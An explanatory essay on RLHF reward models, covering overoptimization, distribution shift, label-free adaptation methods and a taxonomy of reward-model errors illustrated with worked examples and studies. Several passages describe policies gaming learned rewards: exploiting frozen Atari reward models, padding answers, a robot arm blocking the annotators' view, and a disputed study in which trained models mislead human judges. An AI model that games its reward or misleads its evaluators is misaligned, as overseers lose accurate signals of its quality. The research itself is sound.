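# What Unlabeled Policy Outputs Can and Cannot Fix in a Reward Model

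## What is label-free adaptation of a reward model meant to repair?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good. People compare the policy's answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The policy is then trained to get higher scores from the reward model. These scores stand in for the true reward, the unknown function that measures how good a response is by the standard the developers care about.

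As the policy changes during training, it eventually produces responses unlike any in the fixed set of human comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them become less reliable. Label-free adaptation adjusts the reward model to the policy's current outputs without new human judgements. It is appealing largely because human comparisons take time and money to collect, whereas training already produces unlabeled policy outputs (responses sampled from the current policy that no human has judged).

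### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the procedure for language models in a form that later work has largely kept. Developers start with a model that can already produce passable responses, which they now usually obtain by fine-tuning a pretrained model on example answers. They sample several responses to each prompt from this model and ask a person to pick the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time, to get more information from a labeler who had already read the prompt; two is now the common choice. Each judgement is recorded as a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$.

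Developers then fit the reward model $r$ to these records with the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how comparisons arise. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, is the average over the dataset of

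$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the winner of a pair 1.2 and the loser 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Had the person picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the person's choice, so it would have been 0.73 instead of 0.27, nearly three times as large.

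Adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on their difference. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ziegler and colleagues fix it by normalizing the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. More importantly, the loss has no term for a response that nobody compared. The reward model still scores such a response, but only by extrapolating from the pairs in the dataset.

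In the last stage the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually Proximal Policy Optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity that the policy maximizes includes a penalty for drifting:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

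Here π is the policy, ρ is the starting model, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy produces a hundred times as often as the starting model did loses 0.46 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. One of several reasons Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since they expected the reward model to fail outside that range.

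### Overoptimization

When the reward model does fail, continued training raises the scores it gives while the true reward stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An early and clear case comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, a program that could read the true score chose between the clips in place of a person. New comparisons normally arrived throughout training, but for one test the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

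In no game did the new agent, trained on a frozen reward model, do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model scored highly by mistake, so its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw similar temporary dips with live feedback, but saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted the curves in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and explained that, without additional feedback, nobody can correct the loopholes that the agent discovers.

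Careless labeling cannot explain the collapse in cases where a program made the choices by reading the true score. Most of the reward models that learned from the program's choices tracked the true score reasonably well on play from their own training runs. They failed when a different agent, starting from scratch, reached situations unlike those in the training runs.

### A stand-in for human judgement

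Atari games have a true score that an experimenter can always look up, but summaries and chat answers don't, so tracking their quality over a training run would require paying people for a great many comparisons at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They define its scores as the true reward and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimize against the proxy and track the scores from both models.

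Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the experimenters held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 nats for *n* = 1,000.

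In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are now fitted constants, different for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α captures how much real improvement the proxy's score buys at first, and β how quickly it goes bad. In the best-of-*n* formula the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting value at *d* = α/β, so the peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has gone. The formula also passed a real test. The researchers chose it on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked its prediction up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats.

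Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct the model.

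This set-up is now standard, but it cannot include cases where human judges depart from what the developers want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also note that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble a person. Using a gold model much larger than the proxy partly addresses this. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), experimenters do so to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

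*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with bigger models. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons *M* and the KL budget *K*. The gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log *M* or *K*, so optimizing past a budget of about log *M* brings no further gain. That limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. Leaving constants aside, ten thousand comparisons support about 9 nats of optimization, and supporting twice as many nats would take a hundred million comparisons. The theory behind the law assumes that developers choose the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover comparisons between outputs of a policy that has already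 trained on earlier labels, which may be much more useful.

### Distribution shift and the price of new labels

Noise in the reward model is not enough to explain why the true reward falls instead of just growing more slowly. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of every gain in score is real and the other half is noise. The true reward then rises less than the score, but it keeps rising for as long as the score does. In their experiments, the true reward eventually fell, so there had to be another cause.

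Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in their curves comes from a shift in the responses the reward model has to score, though they did not measure this effect separately. They give answer length as an example. Suppose the longer response was always better in the labeled comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit, because no comparison in the dataset contradicts it. Optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths that the starting model never produced, where extra words no longer help but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

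Ackermann and colleagues put this account in statistical terms by comparing two reward models. The first is the best fit to unlimited comparisons of the starting model's outputs, and the second is the best fit to unlimited comparisons of the current policy's outputs. On the current policy's outputs, the first never performs better than the second, and in general they perform equally well only at the first training step, before the policy has moved. A network that cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere will be most accurate where its training pairs are dense, and the policy is leaving that region. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency while the rule that assigns labels to them stays the same. *MetaRM* (2024) reports a related symptom, in which the reward model no longer separates good from bad responses to the same prompt once the policy has shifted.

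The obvious remedy is to ask people about the new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarization. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the starting model's outputs. The process was laborious, with 60,000 human choices, 19 retrainings of the reward model during a run, and pauses in policy training whenever labeling fell behind schedule. The choices were also noisy. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers 46% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that human comparisons yield a few hundred bits per person per hour.

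A stronger model could judge outputs in place of people, and many developers now use one. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that this makes the reward model dependent on an outside judge and limits it to that judge's ability. The approach also assumes that a better judge exists.

### Three ways to do without

Methods that avoid both new human labels and an outside judge fall into three families.

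- **Reweighting the old labels.** Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each existing comparison by an importance weight, the probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting model, so that comparisons resembling the policy's present behaviour count for more.
- **Letting a model label the new outputs.** Wang and colleagues sort the policy's fresh responses by whether their reward model scores them above or below its own estimate of the average for that prompt, and then train the same reward model on the resulting pseudo-labels (preferences that a model or a rule assigns instead of a person).
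- **Aligning internal representations.** Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, fit the old comparisons while also training the network to represent labeled old text and unlabeled new text so similarly that a second network cannot separate them.

The boundaries of label-free adaptation are loose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on policy samples, using either synthetic preferences or representation learning. Wu and Choudhury tested transfer to other languages, noisier posts and longer essays, which is a different kind of shift from the one that occurs as a policy is optimized.

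Papers on all three families report improvements over an unchanged reward model, so there is evidently something to repair. None of the methods adds human judgements about the new outputs, but that need not matter if the old comparisons already contain the correction and the original fit gave them too little weight. It is less clear whether any of these methods can help in the answer-length example, where the reward model has wrongly learned that longer is always better, all its labels fit that rule, and no person has read the answers the policy is now writing.

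## When is a reward model's error distributional, and when is it genuine?

A reward model that scores longer answers higher without limit may have gone wrong in several ways, and retraining it on the same labels can repair only some of them. What matters is whether the existing comparisons contain the correction. On that basis there are four kinds of error:

- In a fit error, the existing labels contain the correction, but the fit gives them too little weight.
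- In a coverage error, the existing labels do not decide the case, and the reward model settled on a wrong answer.
- In a label error, the human judgements themselves depart from the true reward, and the reward model learned them faithfully.
- In a capacity error, no function that the reward model can represent is right on the policy's outputs, however developers weight the labels.

Fit errors are distributional, because changing how much each training pair counts would remove them. The other three are genuine.

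In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the same problems by whether they arise in collecting feedback, training the reward model or training the policy. Their list includes careless annotators, reward models that generalize badly from correct labels, and human values that no single reward function can represent. They note that developers usually respond to a drifting policy by collecting new labels. Whether the old labels would have been enough is a separate question, which is easy to work through with the length example.

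### A hundred comparisons of length

Suppose that answers differ only in their length *x*, and that the reward model is *r* = *a*·*x*, so training only has to find *a*. People have compared 100 pairs of answers, and the lengths in each pair differ by *d* = 100 words. In 95 pairs, the answers are 100 and 200 words long, and people prefer the longer one. In the other five, they are 900 and 1,000 words long, and people prefer the shorter one. All of these preferences are correct, because the true reward rises with length up to some point in between and then falls.

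The Bradley–Terry loss for these pairs is

$$L(a) = -95\,\log \sigma(ad) \;-\; 5\,\log \sigma(-ad)$$

and it is smallest where σ(*ad*) = 95/100, which gives *ad* = ln(95/5), or about 2.9. Every extra 100 words therefore adds 2.9 to the score, at any length. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the policy that best trades score against KL divergence. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With the penalty strength β at 1, each extra 100 words makes an answer 95/5, or 19, times as probable relative to the shorter one. The policy pads its answers, and it goes on padding them after the extra words have stopped helping.

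If we count each of the five long pairs 100 times and the others once, the balance becomes 500 against 95, and *ad* = ln(95/500), or about −1.7. Longer answers now score lower, and the policy stops padding. Any weight above 19 would have made *ad* negative. Reweighting corrected the error without any new judgments, so it was a fit error.

The repair works only near the current policy. The new slope is wrong about all 95 short pairs, and if developers kept it, the policy would shorten its answers past the best length and towards zero. Developers therefore have to update the weights as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a square and the true reward is a rippled surface with many peaks. Their reward model, a network with one hidden layer of four units, is too small to fit the whole surface. It ranked points well near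 the starting policy but badly further out, where the true reward began to fall. Refitting it to the old comparisons with importance weights made it accurate around the policy's new position, so those comparisons evidently contained the information needed to correct it. By the third iteration, the policy was close to optimal.

In the length example, a more flexible reward model would not have needed weights. It could have had one slope for short answers, set by the 95 pairs, and another for long answers, set by the five pairs. Fit errors come from limits on the network or from training that ends before rare pairs have much effect. Ackermann and colleagues assume a limit on the network.

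If the policy writes short answers to some prompts and long answers to others, the straight line has a capacity error. Its single slope is wrong for one group or the other, and the weights only determine which. This error is easy to fix because a large network can fit a curve. Other limits come from information missing from the reward model's input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If developers want each user to get the answer that suits them, but the prompt does not reveal who is asking, no function of prompt and response can score answers correctly for every user. A single score then favours the majority, as Casper and colleagues point out, and the minority's labels look like noise. The studies they cite report agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers, so the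 minority can be large.

### Missing pairs and mistaken pairs

If we remove the five long pairs from the dataset, every remaining pair favours the longer answer. The loss then keeps falling as the slope *a* grows, until regularization or the end of training stops it. Reweighting the remaining pairs can change how fast *a* grows but not its sign, so the error is now a coverage error.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that importance weighting cannot be used when the labeled examples do not cover the new distribution, as is typical in high-dimensional problems. Ackermann and colleagues in effect argue that language models do provide this coverage, because they give every possible response a probability above zero. That is correct, and it would matter a good deal with unlimited comparisons, but it may not help with a finite dataset. If the starting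 model produces a pair of 900-word answers once in a million draws, a dataset of 100,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing none.

A few pairs may not be enough either. If people prefer the shorter of two long answers 70% of the time, a sample of five comparisons has a 16% chance of showing a majority for the longer one, and a weight of 100 would magnify that error. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) calls it Type I reward hacking when poorly covered, inferior options look good because of this kind of statistical error. More comparisons by the same people would correct the error, so it is closer to a coverage error than to a label error.

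The error would be in the labels if the five pairs were put back but judged by tired annotators, who skimmed both answers and picked the one that looked more thorough. On a careful reading they would have picked the shorter. All 100 pairs would then favour length, and giving the long ones a weight of 100 would only reinforce the mistake. Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors. Annotators often earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards cutting corners, and their mistakes can be correlated, so averaging over more people does not remove them.

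Some label errors remain even when annotators are well rested. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. In another case they describe, annotators judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on screen.

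Reweighting can also be the mistake. Suppose longer answers are better at every length, but the tired annotators chose the shorter one in the five long pairs to finish sooner. The dataset is identical to the one at the start, with 95 choices for the longer answer and five for the shorter, but this time the plain fit is right and a weight of 100 makes it wrong.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives the same reversal for a classifier that can only pick a threshold, assigning label 1 below it and 0 above. In a version with round numbers, the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The best threshold is 0.7, which errs only on the top tenth. The new inputs all come from that top tenth. If their correct label is 1, as in the old data, the plain fit gets every one of them wrong and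 reweighting gets every one right. If their correct label is 0, the results swap. The old labels and the new unlabeled inputs are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these can distinguish the two.

### Four errors with the same symptoms

All four errors lead to overoptimization, in which the score rises while the true reward falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the score. This gap measures the size of an error but not its kind.

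Accuracy on held-out comparisons is no better a guide. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a close fit to the preference data doesn't settle what will happen once a policy optimizes against the reward model. In the length example, held-out accuracy is misleading, because the two errors that no weighting can repair would score higher than the fit error. On fresh pairs from the same source, the reward model with the fit error would predict 95% of human choices. The one with the coverage error would predict all of them, because the long pairs are missing from the test as well. So would the one with the label error, because the test pairs come from the same tired annotators.

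*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found something similar in experiments with simulated users. It compared a reward function learned from partly mislabeled preferences with one learned from clean preferences. The one learned from mislabeled preferences was closer to the true reward on the training distribution but further from it on the distribution that the trained policy produced.

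A fit error is visible in the individual pairs. In the first version of the example, the five long pairs account for three quarters of the training loss, so a list of the worst-predicted comparisons would consist entirely of long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises inspecting disagreement instead of treating it as label noise. But five mistaken judgements against length would produce the same list as five correct ones, and a coverage error would not appear on it because there are no pairs to list.

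### When covariate shift holds but does not suffice

Statisticians have developed many methods for covariate shift. Since human preferences stay the same while the policy's outputs change, it is tempting to conclude that those methods must work here. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives the condition as

$$p_{\mathcal{S}}(y \mid x) = p_{\mathcal{T}}(y \mid x)$$

where S is the source of the labeled data, T is the target distribution on which the model has to perform, and here *x* is a whole input (a prompt with two responses) and *y* the label a person would give it. The review sets covariate shift beside concept shift, in which the labeling rule itself changes.

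In the coverage version of the length example, the condition holds perfectly. People preferred the 900-word answer to the 1,000-word answer before training, and they still do. The reward model is still wrong because nobody asked them to compare the two. The condition guarantees that the old rule applies to the new outputs, but to use that guarantee, developers need to know what the old rule was for such outputs, and they can't learn that from their labels.

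Ben-David and colleagues give an extreme case. The labeled points sit at the odd multiples of some small step, and all have label 0. The new points sit at the even multiples, and all have label 1. Covariate shift holds because the groups share no points, so no point changes its label. Shrinking the step brings the groups arbitrarily close together. A threshold can classify either group perfectly, but one fitted to the labeled points gets nearly every new point wrong.

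The construction works because possible inputs vastly outnumber the samples. The two samples then almost never share an input, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Responses of several hundred words almost never repeat exactly, so for them covariate shift is nearly unfalsifiable and, on its own, implies nothing about an unjudged response. Connecting judged responses to unjudged ones requires a further assumption, such as that some function the reward model can represent is accurate on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace such assumptions.

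Adaptation can also fail for image classifiers when covariate shift holds. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes failures of adaptation on pictures with an added black border. The border can hide useful features but rarely changes what the picture shows, so covariate shift holds at least approximately.

The condition can also hold when the labels are wrong. Tired annotators who overrate long answers today will overrate them next month, so the rule that produces their labels is stable. A method that adapted perfectly to the new outputs would reproduce this wrong rule on them. Ackermann and colleagues describe overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification, which fits errors where the relevant comparisons exist and are correct but are outweighed by more numerous ones.

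### Errors that are both

A reward model's error can be both distributional and genuine. For example, a coverage error on long answers is distributional because it does no harm until the policy's outputs shift from short answers to long ones. It is also genuine because the labels never determined how to score long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes policies that discover lengths, styles or formats that were rare in the comparisons. "Rare" could mean five pairs or none, and reweighting is possible only if there are some.

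Length bias in real reward models is partly distributional and partly genuine error. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, where people had compared answers to open-ended questions, training raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in score remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. Those annotators may favour length themselves, so the comparison does not establish that the longer answers were better.

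Singhal and colleagues traced much of the effect to the reward models. In all three datasets, the longer answer won slightly more often than the shorter one. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so length accounted for much of what this reward model had learned from human choices. A different change to its training lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with accuracy at 62.5%, so at least part of the dependence on length was not needed to fit the labels. On RLCD, a dataset of machine-generated preferences, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so longer answers winning more often cannot be the main cause there.

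The comparisons do not reveal the true reward, so we cannot tell from them how much of the remainder is label error. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since thorough explanations with evidence tend to be both longer and better. Length can bias annotators on some prompts and accompany better answers on others.

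This mixture causes problems for corrections that target length alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports on two of them, one that balances the data by length and one that gives the network a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Even after training meant to remove length bias, the reward models measured in *One Bias After Another* (2026) had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between score and length.

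## Which errors do policies exploit, and do new labels remove them?

Developers can't tell what kind of error a reward model has from its scores alone, but they can narrow it down by collecting human comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model on them. If the error disappears, either the old labels lacked the information needed to correct it (a coverage error) or training gave that information too little weight (a fit error). If the error remains, the likely causes are the human judgements or the limits of the reward model.

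Researchers have run this intervention several times, usually to get a better policy. Their results also say something about which errors policies exploit.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Some of the clearest cases come from simulated robots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al.) studies reward misidentification, in which a reward model predicts held-out comparisons well but a policy that optimizes it does badly by the true reward. The robot arms had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true reward chose between recorded attempts, so the labels contained no mistakes unless the researchers added them.

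| Task | Held-out accuracy with 52,326 comparisons | Success with 780 comparisons | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions gave higher scores to the failed policies trained on them than to the successful policies in the last column, so the reward functions caused the failures, not the reinforcement learning.

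In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute one. The two are equal in front of the face, but the policy lowered the signed distance further by carrying the spoon towards the back of the head. This looks like a coverage error. More comparisons from the same source helped, presumably because a few more included the rare positions.

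The policy made the reaching arm fold up and spin. In the recorded attempts, high joint speeds came with slightly higher rewards, and the policy pushed them far beyond anything in the data. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. It also slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons, which suggests that the labels contained some evidence against these inputs, which the fit had not used.

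For scratching, it was not enough to add labels, enlarge the network, or remove irrelevant inputs. Success rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just performed a scratch. This is consistent with a capacity error, although the network may have been able to represent the rule but failed to learn it. There was a clearer capacity error in a version of the feeding task where the reward model could not observe the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, while a policy trained on the true reward, which also could not observe the food, reached 99%.

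A larger network did not reliably help. In one comparison, it was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the recorded attempts (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour (0.71 against 0.60).

Tien and colleagues also tried adding new labels. In each round they recorded ten attempts by the current policy, and the program compared these with one another and with the original attempts. They then trained the reward model and the policy a little further. After 50 rounds the policies still performed poorly, although the reward model's test error was very low. The program's labels were all correct, so by the reasoning above, the remaining possible explanation is capacity. But each round continued from the previous round's policy, and a policy that has already learned bad behaviour may not recover even when its reward model improves.

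Reward models for language have similar trouble with correlated features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names answer length and sycophantic phrasing as features that raise scores without making answers better. Its reward model splits its internal representation into two parts, one that predicts preferences and one from which a second network cannot predict them. It computes the score from the first part alone. The paper reports that this makes scores less sensitive to both features. But the split still relies on the same comparisons, so a feature that helps predict them, as signed distance did for feeding, would tend to stay in the part that sets the score.

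### Fresh labels for language models

In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment, the policies trained with and without fresh labels each used 60,000 comparisons, so any advantage of fresh labels came from which outputs people compared, not how many. The paper's text gives a 71% preference for the policy trained with fresh labels on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The policy trained without fresh labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

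The size of the advantage is uncertain because each figure compares single training runs. On Reddit posts in the same table, a policy trained with 60,000 comparisons beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Fresh labels made no visible difference on two simpler tasks, which were to continue a passage from a book in a happy tone or in vivid, descriptive language. For each task, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Policies trained with and without fresh labels tied on tone, and the one with fresh labels won 52% of the time on description. These policies had moved 10 nats (tone) and 6 nats (description) from the starting model, at least as far as best-of-1,000 sampling would move it. Evidently, a shift of that size doesn't always create an error that a policy can exploit. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need very little data because pretrained language models can learn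 to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples.

Where fresh labels matter, a small number can help a lot. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this idea. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable. A separate reward model labels most of the pairs. At intervals, the method collects a batch of trusted labels, called gold labels, on the policy's latest outputs and updates the reward model with them.

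The experiments included four artificial tasks in which a program or a fixed formula supplied the gold labels. In one, the policy had to fit as many of 30 listed words as possible into a 50-word answer. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons of early outputs, froze it and tracked its accuracy on pairs from the current policy. Its accuracy fell on most tasks, at some points to about 50%, no better than guessing. D2PO's reward model started from 1,600 comparisons and received 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, depending on the task. Its accuracy stayed above chance and in places improved.

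The gold labels were correct by definition, so label errors cannot explain the frozen reward model's failure. Capacity errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because a reward model of the same kind stayed useful once it was trained on recent outputs. The failure was therefore mostly a fit error or a coverage error. Adding fresh labels cannot show which, because they both supply missing information and add weight to neglected information.

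Singhal and colleagues report that on the word-collecting task, D2PO needed 100 fresh labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy was trained on gold labels alone. The saving was less clear on the arithmetic task. They also tried a version in which the policy replaced the reward model and learned from its own labels as well as the gold ones. It failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, but did best on the fourth.

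One batch of new labels is not enough, because the policy then trains on the improved reward model and drifts again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this cycle. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model provided labels by comparing pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The reward models trained on these labels had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 410 million. The penalty for drifting was very weak, so policies could move hundreds of nats from the starting model.

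In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the researchers trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. The number of labels was the same and only the outputs differed, as with Ziegler's summaries. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

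The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. At least some of it arose because each round's labels describe the previous round's policy, and the new policy eventually produces outputs unlike the labelled ones. Wolf and colleagues compared the two reward models' score distributions and found that, in every round, the gap widened again once the policy had moved past the labelled outputs. Capacity error probably contributed too, since reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million.

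They also found that overoptimized policies are hard to repair. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice. When they continued from the latest policy, the mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy's outputs had become too uniform for it to explore alternatives. The robot policies that stayed bad through 50 rounds of fresh labels had also continued training from one round to the next without restarting. A diagnosis therefore needs to test the reward model directly on the policy's outputs or retrain a policy from scratch, rather than only check whether the old policy improves.

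### When the judgements are wrong

Training on fresh labels made summaries more accurate, but it also led the policy to copy. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the policy copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the source text. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source text even better than the policy's summaries.

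Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per policy from each dataset, and 26 and 29 of the copying policy's summaries made only claims that the text supported, compared with at most 20 for the policies that paraphrased more. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. But accuracy alone does not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to good human-written summaries. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it is quick. They noticed the problem too late, partly because quality control is harder when labels have to arrive during training. More comparisons from the same labelers would have reinforced the error, and those labelers would have rated the result as an improvement.

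*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approve wrong outputs. In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Hired readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the other task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

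After reinforcement learning, human approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The reward for programs came from passing the two simplest unit tests, not from human labels. These tests imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

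Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which may account for a significant part of the findings. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

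The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training leads policies to produce misleading outputs. But if the bugs are confined to training, its measurements of people are still relevant to label error. Readers approved more than 40% of wrong answers before any reinforcement learning, and readers with three minutes approved most of the trained policies' wrong answers.

When people are wrong more than half the time, taking a majority vote among more of them makes the labels worse. If five people err independently and each approves a wrong answer 47% of the time, the majority will approve it 44% of the time, but if each approves it 70% of the time, the majority will approve it 84% of the time. A reward model trained on those latter votes would learn the mistake with more confidence than one trained on single judgements.

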